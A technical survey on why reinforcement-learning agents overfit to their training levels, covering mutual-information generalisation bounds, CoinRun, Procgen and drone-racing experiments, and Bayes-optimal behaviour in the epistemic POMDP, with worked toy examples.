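A policy that always looks earns 0.9 both in training and in fresh houses.

These formulas depend on how many training houses look alike to the agent, not on the total number of houses. If 500 training houses each have their own wallpaper, the training-set optimum does no better in fresh houses than tossing a coin. If the same 500 houses share 100 wallpapers, it earns 0.875.

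On each wallpaper where the agent guesses instead of looking, it gains 0.1 in training and loses 0.4 in fresh houses. If the penalty for looking were only 0.01, the agent would gain 0.01 in training and lose 0.49 in fresh houses. A small advantage in training can therefore lead to a large loss elsewhere, if the learning algorithm is precise enough to find that advantage.

Adding training houses can lower the return in fresh houses, which falls slightly from 0.899 at $m = 10$ to 0.895 at $m = 11$. With 11 houses per wallpaper, opening a door that is correct in ten of them earns 0.909 on average, more than looking does, so the training-set optimum now guesses in those cases too. The theorem of Mak and colleagues guarantees that the optimism of the training score does not grow with the sample, but not that performance on fresh instances improves each time the sample grows. For much larger $m$,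 such lopsided splits become very rare, and the training-set optimum looks almost everywhere.

### How much a policy reveals about its training set

Lemma 4 bounds the generalisation gap in terms of the mutual information between the instance set and the trained policy. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If training produces the same policy whatever the levels, examining the policy doesn't help anyone work out which levels it was trained on. The mutual information is then zero, even if the policy is excellent. But someone could learn a great deal about the training levels by examining a policy that stores the correct door for every training house.

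As Bertran and colleagues state it, if all values lie between $-C/2$ and $C/2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left|V^I_\pi - V_\pi\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|}\, \mathrm{MI}(I, \pi)}.$$

The lemma is derived from a theorem about machine learning in general, which Xu and Raginsky (2017) proved in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. It differs from that theorem in two ways.

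The theorem bounds the absolute value of the average gap, so positive and negative gaps can cancel out. Lemma 4 instead bounds the average absolute gap, and that version is false. A policy that always pulls lever A, whatever the training set, has zero mutual information with the set, so by the lemma its training score should always equal its true score. But it scored 1 on the two training machines, and its true score is 1.2. Xu and Raginsky bound the average absolute gap in a separate theorem, which adds $\log 2$ (about 0.69 nats) to the mutual information.

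The constant also differs. For values in a range of width $C$, the original theorem gives

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^I_\pi - V_\pi\right]\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{C^2}{2|I|}\, \mathrm{MI}(I, \pi)},$$

which is half the limit in Lemma 4. The larger constant is valid for the average gap, but it makes the limit looser than necessary.

CoinRun returns run from 0 to 10, so $C = 10$ once 5 is subtracted from every return, which leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose that an agent trains on 500 levels and has an average gap of 2.27, the size of the gap that Bertran and colleagues measured for their baseline agent. With the constant in Lemma 4, the policy must carry at least

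$$\frac{2.27^2 \times 500}{2 \times 10^2} \approx 13$$

nats of information about the instance set, or about 19 bits. With the sharper constant, the minimum is about 52 nats, or 74 bits. Both are small amounts. The seeds of 500 CoinRun levels contain 16,000 bits in total.

The largest possible gap is 10. Even with the sharper constant, the bound is below 10 only if the policy contains less than 1,000 nats of information about the set, which is 2 nats, or about 3 bits, per level. A large neural network can store much more than that, and if it does, the bound guarantees nothing.

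When each house with two doors has its own wallpaper, the training-set optimum stores one bit per house. The sharper bound is then 0.59, close to the true gap of 0.5, whereas Lemma 4 gives a bound of 1.18, more than the largest possible gap of 1. With five houses per wallpaper, the sharper bound is 0.17, well above the true gap of 0.031.

Some later papers use the same formula with a different kind of information. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024), for example, measures how much the policy's output reveals about which training level the agent is currently playing. For 500 equally likely levels, this is at most $\ln 500$, or 6.2 nats. For 500 houses with different wallpapers, the formula would limit the gap to 0.16, but the true gap is 0.5, so the bound does not hold in general for this kind of information.

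The measure is still useful as an indicator of overfitting. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and used a simple classifier to predict the current level from the network's internal features. The classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing. Across games and ways of choosing training levels, agents whose features contained more information about the level tended to have larger generalisation gaps, with a correlation of 0.6.

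A good policy's actions can also reveal the level. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and rejects defective ones. Some levels contain more defective parts than others, so even a perfect inspector's rejections give clues about the level. However, if training always produced this perfect inspector, the mutual information between the learned policy and the training set, as used by Xu and Raginsky, would be zero.

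Reducing the information that an agent's network holds about which level it is in does not by itself improve performance on new levels. Garcin and colleagues trained agents mainly on levels that were hard to identify from the network's features. Of all the methods they compared, this one had the smallest gap between training return and return on new levels, but it also had the lowest scores on new levels, because it reduced the training return by more than it reduced the gap.

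### A "misaligned" objective

Bertran and colleagues conclude from Lemmas 3 and 4 that maximising training return is "misaligned" with the goal of learning a generalisable policy. They explain that the generalisable policy is suboptimal in the sense that knowing the specific instance could improve it.

The reward itself is correct, and a coin is worth the same on every CoinRun level. The training score and the true score use the same reward but average it over different instances, so they can rank policies differently. With two training houses per wallpaper, the training-set optimum has an expected training return of 0.95, and the policy that always looks has 0.9. In fresh houses they earn 0.7 and 0.9. An algorithm that maximised training return perfectly would therefore choose the worse policy, while a less thorough one might choose the policy that always looks. "Misaligned" here describes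 a training objective that ranks policies in the wrong order, whereas in AI safety it often describes an agent with the wrong goal.

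## Do trained agents exploit the instances they were trained on?

Reinforcement learning agents often score much higher on levels they trained on than on new ones. They could be recognising the training levels and playing memorised routes, but an agent may also fail on a new level because it misreads an unfamiliar background or has never practised a certain kind of jump.

### Two agents on CoinRun

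Bertran and colleagues looked for signs of speedrunning by comparing two CoinRun agents. One trained on 500 levels, without the penalty on large network weights that is commonly used to reduce overfitting. The other trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Both trained for 256 million frames and had recurrent networks, so they could remember what they had passed.

| | Agent trained on 500 levels | Agent trained on unlimited levels |
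|---|---|---|
| Return on training levels | 9.74 | 9.14 |
| Return on new levels | 7.47 | 9.05 |

The return is 10 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 if it does not, however long it takes, so the figures can be read as success rates. The agent trained on 500 levels reached the coin in about 97 per cent of episodes on those levels but in only 75 per cent on new ones. The agent trained on unlimited levels succeeded in 90 to 92 per cent of episodes on both.

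Bertran and colleagues also timed the successful runs. On the training levels, the unlimited-levels agent took 4.65 frames longer on average to reach the coin, in episodes that typically lasted 45 to 50 frames. The difference varied widely between levels, with a standard deviation of 8.39 frames.

A faster run gets more reward only because of discounting. Both agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so arriving 4.65 frames sooner multiplies the discounted reward by $1/0.99^{4.65} \approx 1.048$, a gain of about 4.8 per cent. The 500-level agent's higher success rate on the training levels gave a larger gain, about 6.6 per cent. Memory could explain both advantages, since an agent that knows where the saws are can be both safer and quicker.

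The timing on new levels fits this explanation. The 500-level agent's lead shrank to 1.51 frames on these levels, whereas an agent that simply rushed more on every level should have kept its lead. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because it excludes levels where an agent failed, and the 500-level agent failed on a quarter of the new levels.

The two agents also differed in that only the unlimited-levels agent had a penalty on its weights. A third agent, with the same penalty and only 500 levels, took 1.34 frames longer than the unpenalised agent on training levels and 1.73 frames longer on new levels. Subtracting these figures from the original differences leaves about 3.3 frames on training levels and almost none on new ones. Memorised routes would produce this pattern, although each average covers a slightly different set of completed levels.

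A second measure, of how differently the agents behave, is less informative about memorisation. For each level, Bertran and colleagues averaged an agent's action probabilities over the whole episode and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unlimited-levels agent's average. This divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows the more they differ. For the unpenalised 500-level agent, it was 0.57 on both training and new levels. If it measured the use of memorised routes, it should have been higher on the training levels.

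Averaging over the episode also discards the timing of actions. Two agents that jump equally often, one before a saw and the other into it, have a divergence of zero. The weight penalty cut the divergence to about 0.2, but the return on new levels hardly changed, from 7.47 to 7.49. An agent can therefore end up using the buttons in nearly the same proportions as the unlimited-levels agent while hardly improving on new levels.

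A more direct test would change a level the agent knows. If an experimenter puts a saw where the agent used to land, out of its view when it jumps, and the agent still takes the running jump, it is relying on memory. Drone-racing researchers have made a change of this kind.

### An extra gate on a familiar track

In drone racing, a drone has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained on a single track with a general policy trained on many. The general policy practised in 96 simulated environments in parallel, and the training program replaced a track with a newly generated one when the policy stopped improving on it. Both kinds of policy received the drone's orientation and velocity, its previous action, and the positions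 of the next two gates.

Green and colleagues trained a policy on a track called Figure8, then tested it with an extra gate on the path that the drone already flew. The drone cleared the new gate, then lost stability and crashed. In another test, they used a policy trained on a track called BigS to fly a drone on a different track, Kidney. The drone turned right after the first gate, as it had to on BigS, and crashed because Kidney goes the other way.

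These policies have no memory of earlier moments in a flight, so they cannot be replaying a stored list of commands. Each has learned to respond to the observations that occur along one particular route. An added gate makes the next gate nearer, which produces observations the policy has never learned to respond to.

On 40 unseen tracks, the general policy completed a lap without crashing in 69.8 per cent of trials, while the single-track policies never did. The single-track policies were faster on their own tracks. The table below compares them on those tracks with the general policy, which had not trained on any of the four.

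| Track | Single-track policy (seconds per lap) | General policy (seconds per lap) | Extra time for the general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 15% |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 10% |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 37% |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | 9% |

These are simulated laps. On a real drone, the general policy also completed all four tracks, with lap times about 7 per cent longer than in simulation. Green and colleagues describe the general policy as 14.52 per cent slower than the single-track policies, but that figure is the difference in lap time as a percentage of the general policy's time. Relative to the single-track policies' times, the general policy took 18 per cent longer on average.

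Hidden information could explain part of the difference. A policy that sees only two gates ahead cannot plan its line for the third unless it has learned the track. A single network that has to fly every track may also be less precise on each, and the lap times do not separate the two causes. Green and colleagues argue that their results count against a strict trade-off between speed and generalisation, since their policy was also faster than an earlier general one, but the specialists still beat it on all four tracks.

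### How many levels are enough?

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports severe overfitting in agents trained on very few levels of a game based on Zelda. Agents trained on a single level scored close to the maximum on that level, but often did worse than random play on others. Training on four levels helped only slightly.

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a test of pure memorisation. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the experimenters multiplied the rewards in some regions by random numbers between −1 and 1. Agents trained on one random seed learned these scrambled rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds had too much to memorise and learned only the true reward, as long as some of it remained.

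Cobbe and colleagues made the fullest measurements that year. They trained agents with two kinds of network on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and on an unlimited supply. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
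| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 97.9 | 70.5 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 75.6 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

With the larger network, the gap in success rate between training levels and new levels shrinks from 33 percentage points when the agent trains on 100 levels to less than 2 when it trains on 4,000. The success rate of an agent trained on 100 levels was only 1.3 points higher on its training levels than that of an agent trained on unlimited levels, but it was 32 points lower on new levels.

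The smaller network gained more from repetition. It solved almost all levels when it could replay a set of 100, but only nine in ten when levels never repeated. Memorising levels can evidently make up for some of the general skill that a small network fails to learn.

Cobbe and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so arriving 4.65 frames sooner increases the discounted reward by only about 0.5 per cent. Large generalisation gaps can therefore appear even when agents gain little from arriving sooner.

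The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 training mazes. It fell to about 1 point at 64,000 and disappeared at 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the need for memory makes generalising harder in such games, and they question whether their recurrent network was well suited to it.

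Many later Procgen experiments use only 200 training levels per game, few enough that agents can overfit to them. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with a random player on the same levels, which most studies do not do. In Heist, a game of keys and locked doors, agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.88 on new levels, no better than random play at 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play there. The score on new levels did not rise, so what the agents had learned about Heist helped them only on the levels they had trained on.

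Keshari also found that a low score on new levels does not necessarily mean that an agent has memorised its training levels. A tester can either sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely action. In Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. In Fruitbot, always taking the most likely action scored better. Two generalisation gaps are therefore comparable only if the testers chose actions in the same way.

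*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) automatically generated small practice apps and trained agents to operate their interfaces, using 240, 480 or 969 apps. Success on a separate set of generated apps rose with each increase in the number of training apps, whether a vision-language model or program code did the scoring. However, these figures do not include the gap in success between the training apps and new ones.

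### Value estimates that memorise levels

Some of what an agent memorises about its levels may have nothing to do with choosing actions. Many algorithms, including PPO, which most of the Procgen experiments above used, train a network with two parts: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of the current state. The critic's estimate helps the algorithm judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the agent needs only the actor.

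Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the critic may need to recognise a level even when the actor does not. In their example from Ninja, a Procgen platform game with a reward of 10 at the end of each level, two levels open with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs in different colours. The correct move in both openings is to go right, but a trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening position would be worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one.

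The layout on the screen doesn't show how long the level is, so to predict these values the critic has to learn, for instance, that a black background goes with a short level and a blue one with a long level. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels estimated a higher value at the start of the shorter level. During a Ninja level, its estimate also rose almost in a straight line, as if it tracked the number of steps remaining. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow a straight line.

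Raileanu and Fergus then trained agents on six training set sizes, from 200 to 10,000 levels, in Plunder and Maze. With more levels, the agents scored higher on new levels and their value estimates became less accurate. They take this as support for their claim that fitting the values closely harms the policy when the two share a network. The correlation by itself is weak evidence for that, because adding levels could cause both changes independently, by making the levels harder to memorise and by giving the actor more varied practice.

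Measurements of the networks' features support the idea that a level's identity is more useful to the critic than to the actor. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen with either one set of features shared by the actor and the critic or a separate set for each. Compared with the shared features, the separate actor's features contained 20 per cent less information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate critic's contained 35 per cent more.

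When a policy and critic share a network, features that reveal the level do not necessarily mean that the policy exploits it. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) includes a proof that a policy can depend on its training levels at most as much as the features it acts on do. The policy can depend on them much less when the critic alone uses the features that identify the level.

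### When training misses the best policy

The theory in the previous sections is about the best possible policies for a set of instances. A learning algorithm with limited time may find a worse policy, and training on other instances can then work better than training on the target instance itself.

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) named this pattern after a tennis player who prepares for a windy outdoor match on a calm indoor court. They built 60 variations of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In some, they added noise to the transition probabilities, so that a ghost, for example, could occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach. They then compared two agents on the noisy game, one trained on that same game and the other on the version without noise.

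In several of the games, the agent trained without noise scored higher. The difference lasted until training ended at 1,000 episodes, and each result is an average over 500 agents. The effect also appeared with more meaningful changes. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts from the start.

The effect was not universal. Bono and colleagues recorded which actions each agent had tried in which states. When the two agents had explored mostly the same combinations, the one trained without noise tended to do as well or better. When their exploration differed a lot, the agent trained on the target game usually did better, because the other had not encountered some of the situations that arise in that game.

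The gambling machine with two levers, where A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, shows how such a result can arise. Suppose an agent tries each lever once and then settles on the one that paid more, choosing at random if they tie. It settles on A only 60 per cent of the time, and earns 0.52 per pull on average after that. Another agent trains on a machine without noise, where A always pays 0.6 and B always pays 0.4. It settles on A after trying each lever once, and then earns an average of 0.6 per pull on the noisy machine.

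This does not contradict the inequalities. On the noisy machine, no policy beats always pulling A, and an agent that practised there for long enough would find that policy too. Similarly, no agent trained on calm Pac-Man can outscore the best policy for noisy Pac-Man. If such an agent outscores one trained on the noisy game, the one trained on the noisy game has not found the best policy.

Bono and colleagues changed the rules of a game rather than the set of levels, so their experiments do not measure how much agents exploit particular levels. Most of their agents were also tabular, storing a separate number for every action in every state. Bono and colleagues tested one kind of neural network agent, but they leave open whether their conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning in general.

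Neural networks trained on finite sets of levels can fall short in a similar way. Cobbe and colleagues also tested a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, in which the agent must explore a large level to collect several coins. After 2 billion steps, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 15.9 on new levels, more than the first group scored on its own training levels.

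Mak and colleagues' inequality implies that the best possible score on 100 training levels is, on average, at least as high as the best possible score on new levels. The agents trained on 100 levels must therefore have scored well below the training-set optimum. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains a useful range of easier and harder levels, from which agents learn skills that help on every level in the set.

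Green and colleagues trained their general drone policy further on one track at a time. This took on average only 23 per cent as many iterations as training a policy on that track from the start, not counting the general training, which was far longer than the training a single-track policy needs. The resulting policies had lap times as good as or better than those of the single-track policies. Where they were faster, the single-track policy had not found the best way round its own track.

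## How should an agent act on an instance it has never seen?

Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that reads every training map correctly. Suppose it reads only 90 per cent of new maps correctly. Peeking through the windows works 95 per cent of the time, so in a new zoo peeking is better than following the map, even though the map shows where the otters are as clearly as the training maps did.

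The problem is fully observed in the usual sense, because the robot sees a map that shows where the otters are. But the robot cannot learn to read every possible map from a limited number of training zoos. When it cannot read a map, the otters' location is as hidden from it as if it had no map. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability and argue that limited training can produce it in any fully observed problem.

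The robot can do better still if it knows which maps it is likely to misread. Suppose it is confident about 80 per cent of new maps and reads 99 per cent of those correctly, but only 54 per cent of the others, for 90 per cent overall. If it follows the maps it is confident about and peeks in the other zoos, it finds the otters 98.2 per cent of the time. This policy also succeeds in every training zoo, because the robot is confident about every training map, so training return gives no reason to prefer it to a policy that follows every map.

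### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues turn this kind of uncertainty into a decision problem that they call the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). Let $D$ stand for everything that the agent has learned about its training levels. Many possible environments fit $D$ and differ only in how they behave on other levels. The agent starts with a prior $P(M)$, which gives the probability of each environment $M$ before training. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each environment after training:

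$$P(M \mid D) \propto P(M)\, P(D \mid M).$$

Each $M$ is a complete account of how every level works, not a single level. In the zookeeper example, each $M$ is one way of reading maps that gives the right answer for every training map.

An episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of one environment $M$ from the posterior. The agent stays in $M$ for the whole episode and observes the current state $s$ at each step, but does not observe $M$ itself. The full state of the POMDP is therefore the pair $(M, s)$.

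Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that the epistemic POMDP is an interpretation of the agent's objective, not a physical environment. At test time there is one real environment, and the random draw represents the agent's ignorance of which one it is.

The construction is useful because of a result that the 2021 paper calls Proposition 5.1. Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and $J_{\text{epi}}(\pi)$ for its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. If the real environment is a random draw from the prior, and the training data come from that environment, then

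$$J_{\text{epi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\left[\,J_M(\pi) \mid D\,\right].$$

The right-hand side is the policy's expected return at test time, given what the agent saw in training. A policy that does best in the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected test return, and Ghosh and colleagues call it Bayes-optimal. The result assumes a well-specified prior, one that matches how likely each environment was before training. Because the expected return is an average over all the environments that fit the data, a Bayes-optimal policy can still do badly in the real one.

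During an episode, the agent can learn more about which environment it is in. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, its belief changes from $b$ to

$$b'(M) \propto p_M(r, s' \mid s, a)\, b(M).$$

The agent's belief shifts weight toward the environments in which the observed outcome was more likely. Ghosh and colleagues (2022) prove that a Bayes-optimal policy needs only the current state and this belief. The belief plays the same role as in an ordinary POMDP.

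### Three possible labels

The clothing task illustrates how an agent acts on a belief. The agent guesses a picture's label until it is right, and receives a reward of −1 for each mistake. Suppose the posterior for a new picture is 0.6 for "shirt", 0.3 for "coat" and 0.1 for "dress". Each candidate environment labels pictures in a way that agrees with the whole training set, and the environments that label this picture "shirt" have a total posterior probability of 0.6.

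If the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary image classification, it should say "shirt", and the probabilities of the other labels would not matter. They matter when it can guess again. A wrong first guess rules out "shirt" and raises the probability of "coat" to 0.75 and of "dress" to 0.25, so the agent should say "coat" next. Trying the labels in order of probability costs

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$$

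wrong guesses on average, which is the lowest possible cost.

An agent without memory cannot do this, because it sees the same picture before every guess. It can only choose each label $y$ with some fixed probability $q_y$. If $y$ is the right label, the agent needs $1/q_y$ guesses on average, and all but the last are wrong. With $p_y$ as the posterior probability of label $y$, the expected cost is

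$$\sum_y p_y \left(\frac{1}{q_y} - 1\right).$$

The expected number of wrong guesses is lowest when $q_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$, and it then equals $\left(\sum_y \sqrt{p_y}\right)^2 - 1$. In the example, the agent should say "shirt" 47 per cent of the time, "coat" 33 per cent and "dress" 19 per cent, which gives about 1.68 wrong guesses on average.

| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
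|---|---|
| Try labels in order of probability | 0.5 |
| Choose at random according to the current belief, updating it after each mistake | 0.72 |
| No memory, probabilities proportional to square roots | 1.68 |
| No memory, probabilities equal to the posterior | 2 |
| No memory, all three labels equally likely | 2 |
| Always say "shirt" | unlimited; never finishes in 40% of episodes |

A memoryless agent that guesses each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer does no better than one that ignores its beliefs. If it guesses "dress" only 10 per cent of the time, it needs ten guesses on average when the answer is "dress". Under the square-root rule, it needs about five.

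Standard algorithms tend to learn the last policy in the table. The agent can know the label of every training picture, so always giving the same answer for a given picture is optimal during training. Ghosh and colleagues trained their DQN agent on 10,000 pictures from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images with ten labels, and allowed it up to 20 guesses per picture. As described earlier, it repeated its wrong answers on new pictures.

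Because the agent has up to 20 guesses per picture, such mistakes can add many wrong guesses. Suppose an agent's first answer is right for 80 per cent of new pictures. If it repeats its mistakes, it makes $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ wrong guesses per picture on average. Guessing uniformly at random after a first mistake reduces this to about 1.8. An agent that eliminates each wrong label makes at most nine mistakes on any picture, so its average is at most $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$.

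A network with memory could learn elimination, but memory alone is not enough to produce it. Once the agent knows the training labels, it makes no mistakes on those pictures, so a strategy of eliminating wrong guesses earns no more return in training than one of repeating them.

### What the best policy may require

The maze agents that Ghosh and colleagues describe fail in the same way as the label guesser. The agent sees the whole maze from above, so the best policy in a known maze needs no memory. In a new maze, the agent may misjudge a turn and walk into a wall. This leaves it in the same state as before, so it keeps walking into the wall until time runs out. An agent that noticed its move had failed could try a different one.

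The 2022 paper gives an example of a driver who has mostly used main roads and knows little about a side street that may be quicker. Suppose the main road takes 10 minutes and the side street takes 6 if it is clear. If the side street is blocked, the driver finds out after 2 minutes and needs another 2 to get back to the junction, so the whole journey takes 14 minutes. With a 70 per cent chance that the side street is clear, trying it first takes 8.4 minutes on average. A driver without memory could not follow this plan, because on returning to the junction she would turn into the side street again.

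Ghosh and colleagues tested adaptive behaviour on Procgen's Maze in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed record of past play. Their adaptive agent keeps several estimates of how good each action is, and during an episode it gives less weight to those that fail to predict what happens. After learning from 200 mazes, it solved 31 per cent of new mazes, against 24 per cent for an agent with a single estimate. With 1,000 mazes, the figures were 79 and 75 per cent, and the difference was about as large as the uncertainty in each figure. All the agents solved between 92 and 97 per cent of their training mazes. The gains were small on a set of simulated robot-control tasks, and Ghosh and colleagues think this was probably because the data left few rival hypotheses to choose between.

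The best order for trying the options also depends on how long each one takes. In another of their tasks, the agent has to leave a room through one of four doors, and a picture indicates which door is unlocked. The trained agent tended to try nearby doors, sometimes before the most likely one. Suppose one door has a 60 per cent chance of being unlocked and takes ten steps to try, and another has a 40 per cent chance and takes one step. Starting with the nearer door takes 7 steps on average, compared with 10.4 for starting with the likelier one.

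A Bayes-optimal policy may even take an action that is not the best in any candidate environment. In the house with two doors, opening the correct door earns 1, and looking first reduces the reward by 0.1. Suppose the agent knows that the colour of the wallpaper determines which door is correct, but it has trained only in green houses and now enters a blue one. Blue means left in one candidate environment and right in the other, so the best action in each is to open the correct door without looking. Looking first earns only 0.9 in both. But if the two environments are equally likely, opening a door without looking earns 0.5 on average, so the Bayes-optimal policy looks first. Peeking through the windows of a zoo is similar, because every candidate environment has a correct way to read the map, which makes peeking unnecessary for an agent that knows which environment it is in.

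Choosing the policy that is optimal in most candidate environments is also unsafe. Suppose that pressing a button earns 1 in 95 per cent of them and loses 100 in the rest, while not pressing it earns 0. Pressing the button is probably optimal, but its expected return is $0.95 - 5 = -4.05$. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in any one environment from the posterior can do arbitrarily worse at test time than the Bayes-optimal policy. This problem does not arise if a single policy is optimal in every candidate environment, because the agent can follow it without knowing which environment it is in.

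### Why extra randomness is not enough

Memoryless agents may need to act at random, and many algorithms already add some randomness to every decision, for example through entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices unpredictable. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, notes that an agent that guesses labels completely at random will eventually find the right one, while one that always gives the same answer may never do so. But he adds that the randomness should depend on how unsure the agent is.

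Suppose an exit lies beyond ten junctions, and the agent knows the route is either ten left turns or ten right turns, with equal probability. Without memory, it should toss a coin at the first junction and then keep turning the same way, which works half the time. Tossing a coin at every junction works once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that has settled on left turns, but turns right at random a tenth of the time, succeeds in about 17 per cent of attempts. Without these random turns it would succeed in 50 per cent, and they almost never help when the route is ten right turns.

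Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods which add randomness without regard to the posterior can do arbitrarily worse than the Bayes-optimal policy. But they also find that in some tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, entropy regularisation is equivalent to solving an epistemic POMDP with a particular posterior over rewards. Keshari finds that sampling actions randomly helps in some Procgen games and hurts in others, which is consistent with both results.

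### Can an agent compute the posterior?

With three labels, the Bayes-optimal policy can be computed in one line of arithmetic. But in a game with image observations, the agent would need a probability for every set of rules that fits its training levels, and would then have to solve a POMDP whose hidden state is which set of rules is true. Ghosh and colleagues accept that neither step can be done exactly in most interesting problems, and they describe their training method, LEEP, as a crude approximation.

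*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes posterior sampling, the usual substitute. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, acts as if that environment were the real one, and updates the posterior with what it observes. This works well when the agent returns to the same environment many times. In the blue house, it opens a door at random on the first visit, learns which door goes with blue, and earns 1 on every later visit. But it never looks first, because looking is not the best action in any environment it could draw, so on a single test episode it earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.9. Ghosh and colleagues measure generalisation by a single episode, so they prefer methods that explore less thoroughly and lose less reward at the start.

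Another common approximation trains several models on the same data and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested this on a gambling machine with two levers. The training data covered only one lever, which paid half the time. The models' predictions varied about ten times as much for the unseen lever as for the familiar one. An agent trained to do well on average across these models tried the unseen lever at the start of each test episode of 100 pulls, then stuck with whichever lever seemed better. The agent lost slightly when the unseen lever was worse and gained a lot when that lever was better.

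The same method scales beyond gambling machines. On 33 datasets of simulated control tasks, Ni and colleagues found their agent competitive with the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven. They had to let the models simulate several hundred steps at a time to get these results, because with short simulations the agent greatly overestimated the value of actions missing from the data.

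### How much depends on the prior?

The data in the two-lever experiment contain no information about the unseen lever, so the spread of predictions for it must come from other sources, such as the networks' design and random starting weights. These act as a prior, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. Proposition 5.1 gives no guarantee if this prior is wrong.

A wrong prior can be worse than none. Suppose that the agent assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three labels, but among pictures like this one the true frequencies are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If it tries the labels in its preferred order, it makes 1.5 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1 if it tries them in random order. If the prior gives the real environment a probability of zero, no evidence can correct it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, which leaves zero unchanged.

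In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) suggest taking the prior from a large model that has already learned from broad data how things behave. Such a model might have learned, for instance, that maps usually mark buildings with rectangles. They do not test this proposal.

They also discuss the main rival to the Bayesian approach, which is to be cautious about anything that the training data do not cover. In its strict form, the agent chooses the policy whose return is highest in the worst candidate environment:

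$$\max_\pi \min_M J_M(\pi) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{M \mid D}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

This rule needs no probabilities, although someone still has to choose the candidate environments. It often leads to the same action as the Bayesian rule. In the blue house, looking guarantees 0.9, and neither door guarantees anything. The two rules lead to different actions with the unseen lever. The worst candidate is a lever that never gives a reward, so the cautious agent never tries it. Ten trial pulls of such a lever would reduce expected reward by 5, while a lever that gave a reward 90 per cent of the time would add up to 40 over the episode.

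Caution makes more sense where mistakes are irreversible, since an agent cannot learn from an experiment that ends the episode catastrophically. Ni and colleagues accept that some caution may be necessary and argue only against making it the first principle when an agent can learn from experience after training. Their argument is strongest where errors do little harm and feedback is quick, as in the labelling task. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the same Bayesian view to reasoning in language models.

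### Missing facts and missing knowledge

Bertran and colleagues study levels that are partially observable in the ordinary sense. A CoinRun player cannot see a saw beyond the edge of the screen, however well she knows the game. In the problems that Ghosh and colleagues study, the agent sees everything that identifies the level but does not know how such levels work.

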